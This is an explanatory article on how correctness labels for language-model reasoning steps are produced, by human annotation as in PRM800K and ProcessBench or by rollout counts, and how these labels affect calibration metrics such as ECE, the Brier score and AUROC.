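# Ground-truth labels for judging whether a language model's confidence in its reasoning steps is calibrated

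## Step confidence, calibration and the need for a label

A large language model usually writes out its working before it answers a mathematics problem. Researchers call this text a chain of thought or a reasoning trace, and some now ask the model to say, after each step, how confident it is that the step is correct. Software that runs the model could use these ratings to stop, go back or request a check where the working goes wrong. The ratings are only useful for this if they are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the steps a model rates at 90% are correct. Testing calibration requires a label for every step, which is a verdict on whether the step is correct.

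A *step* is one segment of a written solution, divided by a stated rule that varies between papers. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) split solutions wherever the model leaves a blank line. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) also split at blank lines, but then merge neighbouring blocks until each has at least 400 tokens (words or pieces of words), so one step may contain several calculations. The *prefix* at a step is the problem and everything written up to and including that step.

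Take a small invented problem. Pens cost 3 dollars and notebooks 4 dollars; Ana buys six pens and five notebooks and pays with a 50-dollar note; how much change does she get? A model might write:

1. Six pens cost 6 × 3 = 18 dollars. (Confidence: 98%)
2. Five notebooks cost 5 × 4 = 20 dollars. (Confidence: 97%)
3. Together they cost 18 + 20 = 38 dollars. (Confidence: 97%)
4. The change is 50 − 38 = 12 dollars. (Confidence: 96%)

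Each percentage is a *step confidence*, the probability that the model attaches to one of its own steps.

### Where the numbers come from

The simplest way to get a model's confidence in a step is to ask for it. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) has the model number its steps and write two percentages after each, one for "THIS step, taken on its own" and one for all the steps so far. The case for trusting such self-reports goes back to *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), which found that the percentages stated by chat models of that time usually tracked accuracy better than the models' answer probabilities, often with half the error. That study used factual questions with one rating per answer, so its result does not automatically apply to individual steps.

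A second source of step confidence is the probability that the model gives each token as it writes. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, averages the log-probabilities of the tokens in a step and converts the average to a number between 0 and 1. No particular conversion formula is required, and the choice greatly affects the values. On 300 grade-school word problems, one formula put every first-step confidence between 0.802 and 0.818 and another put them all between 0.475 and 0.500, though both ranked the problems identically. It is also unclear what token probability measures. *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (2026) points out that a flawed step can have high token probability and a correct but novel step can have low token probability. A variant avoids part of this problem by asking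 the model a yes/no question about correctness and using the probability it gives each reply. *EpiCaR* (2026) does this for whole answers, with $c = P(\text{yes}) / (P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no}))$.

The last method uses a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states (the internal numbers the network computes as it processes text) instead of its words. Training a probe requires labels. The confidence probe of Subhnil and colleagues learns from the final answer alone, so every step of a trace gets the same label during training. The probe in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) is trained to predict whether the next intermediate answer will be correct, and it can do so to some extent before the model has written that answer out. Both probes output a number that looks like confidence in the reasoning so far, but they are trained to predict different things.

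Like these methods, a *process reward model* (PRM) gives each step a score between 0 and 1 based on the prefix. But a PRM is a separate model trained for that job, so its score isn't the language model's own confidence in the step. PRMs matter here because researchers developed the best-known step-labelling methods to train them.

### Calibration and three ways to score it

A model is perfectly *calibrated* if, for every level of confidence $p$,

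$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p.$$

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) notes that no real system is perfectly calibrated. The practical question is therefore how far off a model is. Suppose a model gives five steps 90% confidence, and four of them are right. It gives another five steps 60% confidence, and two of them are right.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts the ratings into $M$ bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of the $N$ ratings:

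$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

In the example, the gaps are 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Each bin holds half the steps, so the ECE is 0.15. Papers calculate ECE in different ways, and their results are comparable only when the methods match. Ten bins of equal width are common, but Tian and colleagues square the gaps, and *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) replaces the bins with a smoothed curve.

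The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between each confidence $c_i$ and its label $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

For a step given 90% confidence, the squared error is 0.01 if the step is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong. At 60% confidence, the errors are 0.16 and 0.36. The average over the ten steps is 0.225, where lower is better.

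*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, ignores the size of the numbers and looks only at their order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct step has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with half credit for ties:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c^{+} = c^{-}).$$

Pairing each of the six correct steps with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. The correct step has the higher rating in 12 pairs and the same rating in 10. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71, compared with an expected 0.5 for random ratings.

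The scores can disagree completely. Here are three ways of rating the same ten steps, with ten equal-width bins for the ECE:

| Ratings | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps at 90%, five at 60%, as above | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| Every step at 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| Correct steps at 99%, wrong steps at 98% | 0.39 | 0.384 | 1.00 |

A model that writes 60% after every step is perfectly calibrated on this set, since six in ten steps are right, but its confidence doesn't show which ones. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that simply predicting the overall accuracy every time can push ECE toward zero. Step-by-step solutions are prone to this problem. If a ten-step solution contains one bad step, a constant 90% gives a perfect ECE but doesn't help find the error.

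The model in the bottom row has the opposite fault. It ranks every correct step above every wrong one, but gives the wrong steps confidence close to 100%. Self-reported confidence is often badly scaled like this, which is why *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) evaluates it by AUROC alone. This fault is easier to correct than the other, because a formula fitted afterwards can convert 98% and 99% into very different values but can't separate steps that all have the same rating.

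The Brier score penalizes both faults because it is the sum of a calibration term and a term for how well the ratings separate right from wrong. These terms are 0.025 and 0.200 for the top row, and 0 and 0.240 for the constant 60%. The model in the top row therefore has the worse ECE but the better Brier score, 0.225 against 0.240.

### Why steps have no answer key

All three scores depend on knowing which items are correct. This is easy to check for a final answer, because the dataset supplies the right number and a program compares it with the model's, allowing for different ways of writing the same expression. Most steps have no comparable check. A dataset may include a worked solution, but the model may take another route. Subtracting the pens first, 50 − 18 = 32, and then the notebooks, 32 − 20 = 12, also gives Ana's change. The 32 is correct, but it doesn't appear in the solution above.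 Theron, who uses a language model to find the errors, has to tell it explicitly that a valid method different from the reference is not an error.

When step labels are missing, the correctness of the final answer can be used instead. Zhao does this because step labels were unavailable, and calls the result "predictive calibration" of eventual success. It does not measure calibration on the steps themselves, because correct answers can rest on bad steps. Mavi, Jaroria and Sun (2025), in *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks*, found this in 60 of 879 test cases from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In one case, the model assumed that two people were 5 and 15 years old, which the problem did not state, but the answer was still right because only the sum of their ages mattered. GPT-5 labeled the steps in that study by comparing each one with the dataset's own solution, and the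 researchers estimated its accuracy at above 96% after manually reviewing 100 samples per dataset. Theron's checking model found errors in 2,017 traces, 231 of which still ended in the correct answer.

Measuring calibration therefore requires labels for whether the steps are correct. People can read and judge the steps, which is slow and expensive, or a program can have a model finish the solution many times from a given step and count how often it succeeds. Both methods first require a definition of "correct".

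### Three events that a confidence could refer to

The narrowest meaning is *local validity*: the step follows correctly from the problem and the earlier steps, even if those steps were wrong. The label $L_t$ is 1 if step $t$ is locally valid and 0 otherwise.

*Prefix correctness* means that every step so far is valid, so $C_t = L_1 \times L_2 \times \dots \times L_t$. It holds until the first invalid step, called the *first error*, and fails from there on, even if later steps are valid. Even a model with perfectly consistent beliefs should give different probabilities for $L_t$ and $C_t$. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being valid given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all ten are valid is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%.

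*Success probability* looks forward. It is the chance that a named model $\pi$, continuing from the prefix $s_t$, ends with the correct final answer:

$$V_t^{\pi} = P_{\pi}(\text{final answer correct} \mid s_t).$$

It belongs to the prefix and the model together, so it changes when a different model does the continuing.

The three are hard to tell apart until something goes wrong, such as an arithmetic error. Suppose the model solving Ana's problem writes 5 × 4 = 25 at the second step and carries on from there. The success probabilities below are invented for illustration.

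| Step | Locally valid? | Prefix correct? | Success probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pens: 6 × 3 = 18 | Yes | Yes | 0.95 |
| 2. Notebooks: 5 × 4 = 25 | No | No | 0.20 |
| 3. Total: 18 + 25 = 43 | Yes | No | 0.05 |
| 4. Change: 50 − 43 = 7 | Yes | No | 0.01 |

At the incorrect step, local validity and prefix correctness both fail, but the model may still notice the mistake, repair it and reach the right answer. In Theron's experiments, four models that continued from prefixes ending at a first error reached the right answer between 3.0% (Phi-4) and 21.4% (Qwen2.5-7B) of the time. A rating of 20% after step 2 could therefore be well calibrated as the probability that the final answer will be right, but far too high as the probability that the multiplication is correct.

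The two backward-looking events also differ at step 3. The step is locally valid because 18 plus 25 is 43, so a model is right to be 95% confident in its local validity. But the prefix contains an earlier error, so if the label records prefix correctness, the same 95% is a severe error, and its contribution to the Brier score rises from $(0.95 - 1)^2 = 0.0025$ to $(0.95 - 0)^2 = 0.9025$. Theron acknowledges that high local confidence after the first error is often logically valid and not a failure of self-monitoring.

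A model's probability of success can also be low when it has made no mistake. For example, it may write a correct first step on a problem it almost never solves, but the hard part still lies ahead. Subhnil and colleagues found many such problems in a set of hard mathematics questions. In the largest group of incorrect traces from their two models, sampled continuations almost never succeeded from any point, even when they started from the problem alone.

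Researchers also disagree on how to label the steps after an error. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, use a separate class, "accumulation error", for steps like step 3 above that are valid in isolation but build on a false premise. They trace which earlier steps each step relies on, so they would count a later step that didn't use the 25 as correct, even though its prefix contains an error. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, marks a later step wrong if it takes an earlier error as fact and uses it to advance the argument, but not if it merely restates the argument so far. It would therefore mark step 3 wrong.

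A prompt can leave unclear which event the model is supposed to rate. "How confident are you in this step?" could refer to whether the step itself is correct, whether the solution is correct up to that point, or whether the final answer will be correct. A probe or a token probability involves no question, so the researcher determines the event by choosing what to compare the number with. Any claim about whether a model's step confidence is calibrated therefore depends on which event the model was rating and which event the label records.

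## How people label reasoning steps

To label solutions by hand, researchers divide each one into steps, tell annotators what counts as an error, collect their verdicts, and settle or discard cases where annotators disagree. Choices at each stage affect what the labels mean and which steps are included in the calibration test.

### PRM800K

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) introduced PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. The team at OpenAI built PRM800K to train a process reward model. They fine-tuned GPT-4 to put each step on a new line and used this single model to write all the solutions, so nobody had to divide them into steps afterwards.

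Labelers rated each step positive, negative or neutral. Under the instructions, a neutral step is appropriate in context, reasonable and correct, and contains only calculations that are easy to verify. A positive step meets the same conditions and also makes progress towards the solution. Every other step is negative. A labeler following these definitions would therefore rate some locally valid steps negative, such as a true statement that had no place in the solution or a correct calculation too long to check easily.

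Lightman and colleagues included a neutral rating for ambiguous steps, such as a subtly misleading remark or a poor suggestion that is technically valid, so that they could decide later how to count them. Their best scoring method counted neutral steps as correct. Anyone using the data to test calibration also has to decide how to count neutral steps, and the choice changes the share of steps counted as correct.

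Labelers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, because the researchers did not want to bias them towards one method. Before the main phase, every labeler rated 30 test questions on which the researchers had already marked the steps that could reasonably count as wrong. Only those who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time could continue. The researchers mixed another 10 to 20 such questions into each later round and removed labelers whose quality fell too far. These checks measured agreement with the researchers, not agreement among labelers. The 75% threshold allows considerable disagreement, but it is a minimum for admission, not an estimate of the dataset's error rate.

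Labeling had two phases. In the first, which produced about 5% of the data, labelers rated several possible continuations at each step and could write their own if all of them were bad. This was slow, and many of the continuations were repetitive. In the second phase, labelers read a complete solution and stopped at the first negative step. Lightman and colleagues give two reasons for stopping there. First, it simplified the comparison with labels based only on final answers, because the step labels for a wrong solution then add only the position of the first mistake. Second, it limited the labelers' work. Without an answer key, a person has to find a mistake to establish that a solution is wrong, so marking the first mistake takes no extra work.

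In the second phase, the researchers mostly chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their current reward model, because they expected to learn more from those. The sample is therefore not representative of the model's output. Only 13.2% of second-phase solutions end in the correct answer, compared with 85.1% in the first phase. A model whose confidence matched its ordinary accuracy would probably look overconfident on the second-phase solutions.

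### ProcessBench

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test set for systems that look for errors in mathematical reasoning. Each of its 3,400 solutions has one label, which gives the position of the earliest error, or −1 if there is none. The problems come from GSM8K (400 solutions) and from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (1,000 each). The last two are collections of Olympiad-level problems. Within each group, the researchers took equal numbers of solutions with correct and incorrect final answers, so the proportion of errors again differs from that in an unselected sample.

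Twelve models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. Some left a blank line after every short remark, while others put several pieces of logic into one paragraph. The researchers removed all the line breaks and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert new ones so that each step was logically complete. The model also altered the text in under 0.5% of cases, and the researchers dropped any solution whose final answer changed.

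Uniform steps make the annotators' task clearer but complicate a test of confidence. If a model rated its steps as it wrote them, its ratings apply to the original steps, and a new step may contain two ratings or none. The researcher would have to collect new ratings. How a solution is divided also changes the proportion of correct steps. A solution with one faulty calculation has 80% of its steps correct when divided into five steps and 90% when divided into ten.

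The instructions list mathematical, logical and conceptual errors, as well as errors of completeness, where a necessary condition or justification is missing. A true statement can therefore count as an error if the solution needed to justify it and did not. The list is not exhaustive, and the researchers encouraged annotators to use their own expertise.

All the annotators had doctoral-level mathematical expertise and had passed an examination and a tutorial. They still hesitated over competition problems when they were unsure of the right approach, which made their work slower and less reliable. The researchers therefore gave them the reference solutions from the original datasets, but told them to check the model's own solution step by step. Lightman and colleagues had not given their annotators reference solutions. A reference solution helps annotators with problems they can't solve, but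 it may also make a valid, unfamiliar approach look wrong. Neither team labelled the same solutions with and without a reference, so the size of this bias is unknown.

Three experts judged each solution at first. If they disagreed, the researchers added a fourth and, if needed, a fifth, until three gave the same answer. If no three of the five agreed, the researchers discarded the solution.

| Problems | Final label | First three agreed | Needed a fourth | Needed a fifth |
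|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Error | 66.7% | 21.3% | 12.1% |
| GSM8K | Correct | 95.9% | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| MATH | Error | 59.4% | 24.4% | 16.2% |
| MATH | Correct | 91.9% | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| OlympiadBench | Error | 52.8% | 24.1% | 23.1% |
| OlympiadBench | Correct | 85.0% | 9.1% | 5.9% |
| Omni-MATH | Error | 47.8% | 25.6% | 26.6% |
| Omni-MATH | Correct | 80.1% | 13.7% | 6.2% |

Agreement is lower on flawed solutions partly because annotators have to pick the same step out of several, whereas there is only one way to mark a solution as error-free. Agreement is also lower on harder problems. Even among solutions whose final label was "correct", the first three experts agreed on 95.9% for GSM8K but only 80.1% for the more difficult Omni-MATH.

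The percentages cover only the solutions that the researchers kept after discarding about 30%. The first three experts, who were mathematicians with access to a reference solution, all agreed on about 66% of the 3,400 kept solutions. If the discarded solutions are included, that falls to roughly 46% of the solutions that entered annotation.

The voting rule keeps a solution if at least three of the five experts give the same answer. A split between two answers always meets this threshold, so a solution is discarded only if the experts give at least three different answers, such as "step 3", "step 5" and "no error". The labels that remain don't show how many experts agreed. On Omni-MATH, 26.6% of the error labels rest on three votes out of five, but they look the same as unanimous labels.

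### Steps after the first error

Zheng and colleagues label only the first error because they consider the correctness of later steps debatable, as it is for the total of 43 in Ana's problem.

A solution from PRM800K shows how much the labels depend on the convention for steps after the first error. The problem asks for the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000, and the model wrote 16 steps. The third step factors 200,000 as $2^9 \times 5^4$ instead of $2^6 \times 5^5$. The labeler rated that step negative and stopped. The next eleven steps work out the prime factors of 20! and state how to find a greatest common factor. All eleven are true, and none uses the mistaken factorization. The last two steps do use it and arrive at 320,000 instead of 40,000.

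| Rule for the steps after the error | Correct steps | Wrong steps | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 2 | 1 | 66.7% |
| Mark them all wrong | 2 | 14 | 12.5% |
| Judge each one locally | 15 | 1 | 93.8% |
| Mark wrong only those that rely on the error | 13 | 3 | 81.3% |

The two steps before the error were rated neutral, which the table counts as correct. If the model had stated 90% confidence after every step, its average confidence would be within four percentage points of its accuracy under local judging, but more than 77 points too high if every step after the error counted as wrong.

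If the steps after the first error are left out, as in ProcessBench and the second phase of PRM800K, every remaining step follows a correct prefix. Local validity and prefix correctness then give the same label, so researchers don't have to choose between them. But the test cannot measure a model's confidence after its reasoning has gone wrong, which is when a warning would be most useful. Each solution also contributes at most one wrong step, always the last one labelled, so a step's position alone helps predict whether it is correct.

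*AutoPRM* (2024) marks every step after the first significant error as incorrect, so a step's label reflects whether the solution is correct up to that point. This suits a rating of all the work so far, but not a rating of one step on its own. *AutoPRM* takes its definition of a significant error from Uesato and colleagues (2022). A step qualifies if its reasoning is incorrect, or if the correct solution can no longer be reached without revising that step. To apply the second condition, an annotator has to judge whether the correct solution is still reachable without such a revision, as well as whether the step is valid.

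Marking every step after the first error as wrong causes more trouble with models that check their own work. *Beyond the First Error* points out that in long chains of thought, a model may notice and correct a mistake, so correct and incorrect steps alternate. After the correction, the prefix still technically contains an invalid step, but marking later steps wrong for that reason would mislead a reader who wants to know whether to trust the current line of argument.

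An annotator can also trace which later steps depend on the mistake. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Hard2Verify* for model-written proofs of recent Olympiad-level problems. They label a step incorrect if it derives from a mistake or relies on a result without properly justifying it. They reject the "error carried forward" rule that many examiners use, which gives credit for valid work based on an earlier mistake. Annotating 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, with three rounds of review, took more than 500 hours, or over 16 minutes per step. They labelled 780 of the steps (42%) incorrect, partly because the problems are hard and partly because the labels count the consequences of a mistake as well as the mistake itself.

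Long solutions make this double counting worse. When researchers pool the steps from all solutions, one early slip in a 30-step solution can add more steps labeled wrong than ten slips in short solutions. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that use software tools, therefore reports both how accurate the tested systems are over all steps and how often they find the first error. A calibration study that labels every step could similarly report one score for steps up to the first error and another for those after it.

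### What happens to disputed cases

Discarding solutions on which experts disagree makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also removes the steps on which doubt would be most reasonable. Suppose a model writes 100 steps. Annotators agree on 80 of them, of which 76 are correct. They disagree on the other 20, of which a longer investigation would show 12 to be correct. If the model rates all 100 steps at 95%, it is overconfident, with an expected calibration error of 0.07. If it rates the agreed steps at 95% and the disputed ones at 60%, its error is zero. Once the researchers discard the disputed steps, both sets of ratings have an error of zero, so the test cannot tell them apart. It would also miss a model that was far too doubtful about the disputed steps.

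ProcessBench discards whole solutions over disputed steps, so it also loses the undisputed steps in them. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded solutions may involve the hardest problems and that removing them could bias the set, but say such problems may be beyond their annotators' abilities. This is a fair defence for a benchmark that tests error finding, since a wrong label would penalize a system that was right. The defence is weaker for calibration, which requires testing whether a model's confidence falls when a step is hard to judge.

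Like ProcessBench, *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark for logical and scientific reasoning, started with three annotators per solution and discarded some of the material, in this case about 15%. For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues left out labels from tasks that the labeler could not complete. Some of those tasks probably had unclear problems, but others may have contained steps that a careful person could not judge.

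Relabelling and adjudication can keep more of the disputed cases. *ProJudge* (2025), which covers several disciplines and includes problems with images, sends a solution back for new labels when its annotations differ significantly. However, it collects repeated annotations only for a random subset, so it would miss most disagreements. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of errors in physics reasoning, uses adjudication. Physicists labelled 174 of its 237 solutions, and a group of language models debated them separately. The lead author then combined the two sets of labels without knowing which source had proposed which label in a dispute. This settled 42 labels that a consensus rule might have discarded. The author's decision settled 16 of the 24 solutions that had a correct answer but contained an error. Those hard cases stay in the test, but their labels depend on one person's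 judgement.

Publishing every annotator's verdict would be more informative for calibration than publishing a single label per step. A step that three out of five experts consider correct could then have a label of 0.6 instead of 1, or researchers could report calibration separately for unanimous and disputed steps. A label of 0.6 would show that informed people disagree about the step, but it would not mean that the step had a 60% chance of being correct, since experts can make the same mistake.

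Agreement between people can also depend on which solutions they review. For *AudioProcessBench*, two people independently reviewed 200 solutions and agreed on the position of errors more than 95% of the time. But those solutions were randomly sampled from the group on which two language models had already agreed about every step. The result supports using fewer human checks for that group, but it does not show how well people would agree on the rest.

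### Errors that consensus leaves behind

Some annotation mistakes are easy to catch because a solution with a wrong final answer must contain at least one wrong step, unless the reference answer is itself mistaken. Zheng and colleagues removed the solutions, fewer than 1%, that had wrong answers but were marked as free of errors, and noted that most were for Olympiad-level problems. No such check exists when the final answer is right, or when an annotator rejects a valid step or picks the wrong step as the first error. The researchers accept that some labels are probably still inaccurate, particularly on the hardest problems.

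Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, looked for missed errors in another dataset, IMO-GradingBench, where people had graded each proof as a whole. They had language models check each proof several times and rejected it if any check found a flaw. They then read cases where a model had rejected a proof that the human grader had given full marks. Of 20 such rejections by GPT-5, they judged that nine were for critical errors the grader had missed, nine were for minor slips, and two were baseless. For Gemini 3 Pro Preview, eight of ten rejections were for critical errors. A much smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, correctly identified a critical error in only one of 20 cases, and 18 of its objections were baseless.

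These counts do not give an error rate for human labels. The team reviewed only proofs that a model had rejected, and it had an incentive to find grading mistakes because each one made its own method look better. The labels also cover whole proofs, not individual steps. Still, the counts show that a competent human grader can miss a serious flaw in a difficult proof, and that judging strong models against such labels may make the models look worse than they are. Confidence ratings would have the same problem, since a model that gave a low rating to a flawed step the annotators had accepted would be penalized for a correct judgment.

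The same uncertainty affects comparisons with human step labels. Theron tested a model judge on 100 flawed solutions from the GSM8K and MATH parts of ProcessBench. The judge picked the labelled step in 85 solutions and an adjacent step in another nine. An off-by-one result could be the judge's mistake, the annotators' mistake, or a reasonable disagreement about where the error begins. The test left out the two Olympiad-level parts, where the human experts agreed least.

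### Correct steps outside mathematics

In mathematics, annotators at least share the idea that a step should be true or should follow from what came before. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) uses a different standard for questions about a supplied text. It calls a step "faithful" if the text supports each of its claims directly or if the claims follow logically from the text. The label depends only on the text, so a step that repeats a false statement from it counts as right, and a true step based on general knowledge counts as wrong if the text does not support it. This definition does not fit some questions, such as exam questions that ask which new fact would weaken an argument, because the passage can't support a fact that it does not contain. The researchers filtered out such questions automatically, which removed 65% of one exam dataset and 52% of another.

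GRACE labels every step, including those after an error. Two annotators worked independently on each solution, and a third person settled their disagreements after discussing them with both. Cohen's kappa was 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is high given that the 437 solutions were chosen from cases on which three language models had disagreed. Because of this selection, GRACE contains more doubtful steps than an ordinary sample would, whereas ProcessBench contains fewer. A model could appear poorly calibrated on one and well calibrated on the other partly because of this difference.

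REVEAL, a dataset by Jacovi and colleagues (2024), separates two questions that *GRACE* combines. According to Pham and colleagues, REVEAL's annotators judge whether evidence supports a step and whether the step is logically correct. The evidence comes from a search made after the model answers, so the model did not have it while reasoning. A step can pass one test and fail the other, for example by drawing a valid conclusion from an unsupported claim. A single confidence rating can be calibrated for both tests only if steps at each confidence level pass the two tests equally often.

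## How rollouts label reasoning steps

A rollout label replaces a human's judgment of a reasoning step with a count of how many continuations from that step end in the correct answer. *MATH-SHEPHERD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used this method to label about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, and several later datasets follow the same procedure.

### From continuations to labels

To label step $t$ of a solution, the researcher needs a problem with a known answer $a^*$ and a language model to write the continuations, called the *completer*. The procedure has four steps:

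1. Take the prefix $s_t$.
2. Sample $k$ continuations from the completer, each running to a final answer. Each continuation is a *rollout*.
3. Compare the final answers $a_1, \dots, a_k$ with $a^*$.
4. Turn the number of matches into a label.

The *soft* label is the share of rollouts that succeed:

$$y_t^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*].$$

The *hard* label is 1 if any rollout succeeds:

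$$y_t^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_j = a^* \text{ for at least one } j,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the flawed solution to Ana's problem, the model writes 5 × 4 = 25 at the second step. If the completer continues from there eight times, six rollouts might use the 25 and answer 7 dollars, while two correct the error and answer 12. The soft label would then be 2/8 = 0.25 and the hard label would be 1, or "correct", although any annotator would mark the multiplication wrong.

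Wang and colleagues define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, because they consider reaching a well-founded result the purpose of reasoning. The hard label in this example is correct by that definition, since the correct answer was still reachable after the multiplication. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their definition makes the labels somewhat noisy.

The program checks only the final answer, so a rollout that reaches the correct answer through two mistakes that cancel out counts as a success. The method also requires an answer key. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* that this rules out open-ended tasks, which would include the Olympiad proofs that Pandit and colleagues labelled by hand.

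Where an answer key exists, rollouts take far less time than human labeling. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) produced 101,000 training samples in about 174 GPU hours, using a small completer with 1.5 billion parameters. Running rollouts only on solutions with wrong final answers reduced the time needed. By comparison, Pandit and colleagues needed more than 500 hours of human work for 200 solutions.

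### What a soft label estimates

Each rollout from a prefix either succeeds or fails, and its chance of success is the success probability $V_t^{\pi}$ of the completer $\pi$, written $p$ from here on. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, therefore model the number of successes as a binomial variable, like the number of heads in $k$ tosses of a biased coin. On average the soft label equals $p$, and its standard error is

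$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{k}}.$$

| Success probability | 1 rollout | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Studies in this literature most often use eight rollouts, which give a rough estimate. If the true probability is 0.5, about 29% of soft labels will be off by 0.25 or more. Halving the standard error takes four times as many rollouts. Zhang and colleagues at Qwen, who also used eight, call their estimates high-variance and relatively crude, but add that the benefit of more rollouts may not justify running them.

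*MM-PRM* (2025) describes the labels as unstable because of this variance, especially on long or complex chains of reasoning. But the formula has no term for length, so a long chain makes the label noisier only if it moves the success probability closer to one half. When the success probability is low, the error is large relative to that probability. At $p = 0.05$ and $k = 8$, for example, the standard error is 0.08, which is larger than the probability being measured.

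Noise in individual soft labels tends to average out in expected calibration error, which compares average confidence with the average label in each bin. With 400 steps in a bin, each with a standard error of 0.18, the standard error of the average label is about 0.01. A study can therefore use few rollouts per step if it has many steps. The Brier score squares the error on each step, so noise raises the score instead of cancelling. If the right probability is 0.5 and a model gives exactly that, its expected Brier score is 0.031 against soft labels from eight rollouts and 0.25 against labels from one, so Brier scores are comparable only when they use the same number of rollouts per step.

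More rollouts reduce the sampling error, but the estimate still applies to only one completer. Ding and colleagues write that a process reward model trained on such labels learns how likely the completer is to reach the answer, which differs from whether the step is correct because the completer makes mistakes too. They try to correct for this by accounting for how often the completer solves the problem from scratch.

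The completer's training also affects the labels. Wang and colleagues compared versions of one 70-billion-parameter completer on 160 steps they had labelled by hand. When they removed the problems behind those steps from the completer's training data, its labels matched the human ones much less closely. They concluded that a completer works best if it has already seen the questions. This recommendation is awkward for testing step confidence, because a completer that has seen a problem may be much more likely to solve it than the model whose confidence is being tested.

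A step's label depends on the completer's behavior as well as its knowledge. A model that reviews its own work recovers from more mistakes, so the steps containing those mistakes get higher labels. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) treats this "reflection-induced overestimation" as a fault to correct. The labels are too high if they are meant to record whether a step is correct, but accurate if they are meant to record the chance of success. The completer's definition also includes sampling settings such as the temperature, which controls how varied the continuations are. A study that reports "success probability" without naming the model and its settings has therefore not fully specified what it measured.

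### Why a hard label depends on the number of rollouts

A hard label is 0 only if all $k$ rollouts fail, which happens with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance that a step gets the label "correct" is therefore

$$P(y_t^{\text{hard}} = 1) = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

This chance rises with each additional rollout, even though the step itself stays the same. The table shows the formula's results for the flawed solution to Ana's problem, using the invented success probabilities given earlier.

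| Step | Success probability | "Correct" with 1 rollout | With 8 rollouts | With 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pens: 6 × 3 = 18 | 0.95 | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 2. Notebooks: 5 × 4 = 25 | 0.20 | 20% | 83% | Over 99.9% |
| 3. Total: 18 + 25 = 43 | 0.05 | 5% | 34% | 96% |
| 4. Change: 50 − 43 = 7 | 0.01 | 1% | 8% | 47% |

With 64 rollouts, the faulty multiplication is almost always labelled "correct", and even the wrong final answer gets that label nearly half the time. More rollouts make a soft label more accurate, but they also make a hard label more likely to be 1 for every prefix from which success is possible.

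A hard label roughly indicates whether the success probability $p$ exceeds a low cutoff. With eight rollouts, a step is more likely than not to be labelled "correct" once $p$ passes 8%. The cutoff is 4% with 16 rollouts and 1% with 64. Li and colleagues used a visual-reasoning dataset with 16 rollouts per step, so "correct" is a slightly weaker claim there than in the datasets with eight.

Wang and colleagues compared rollout labels with human labels on 160 steps. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, hard labels matched the human ones 86% of the time at four rollouts, but agreement fell with more rollouts, which they attributed to false positives. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones as rollouts increased. The sample was small and came only from GSM8K, whose problems are easy enough for a completer to recover from many errors, so four rollouts can't be assumed safe in general.

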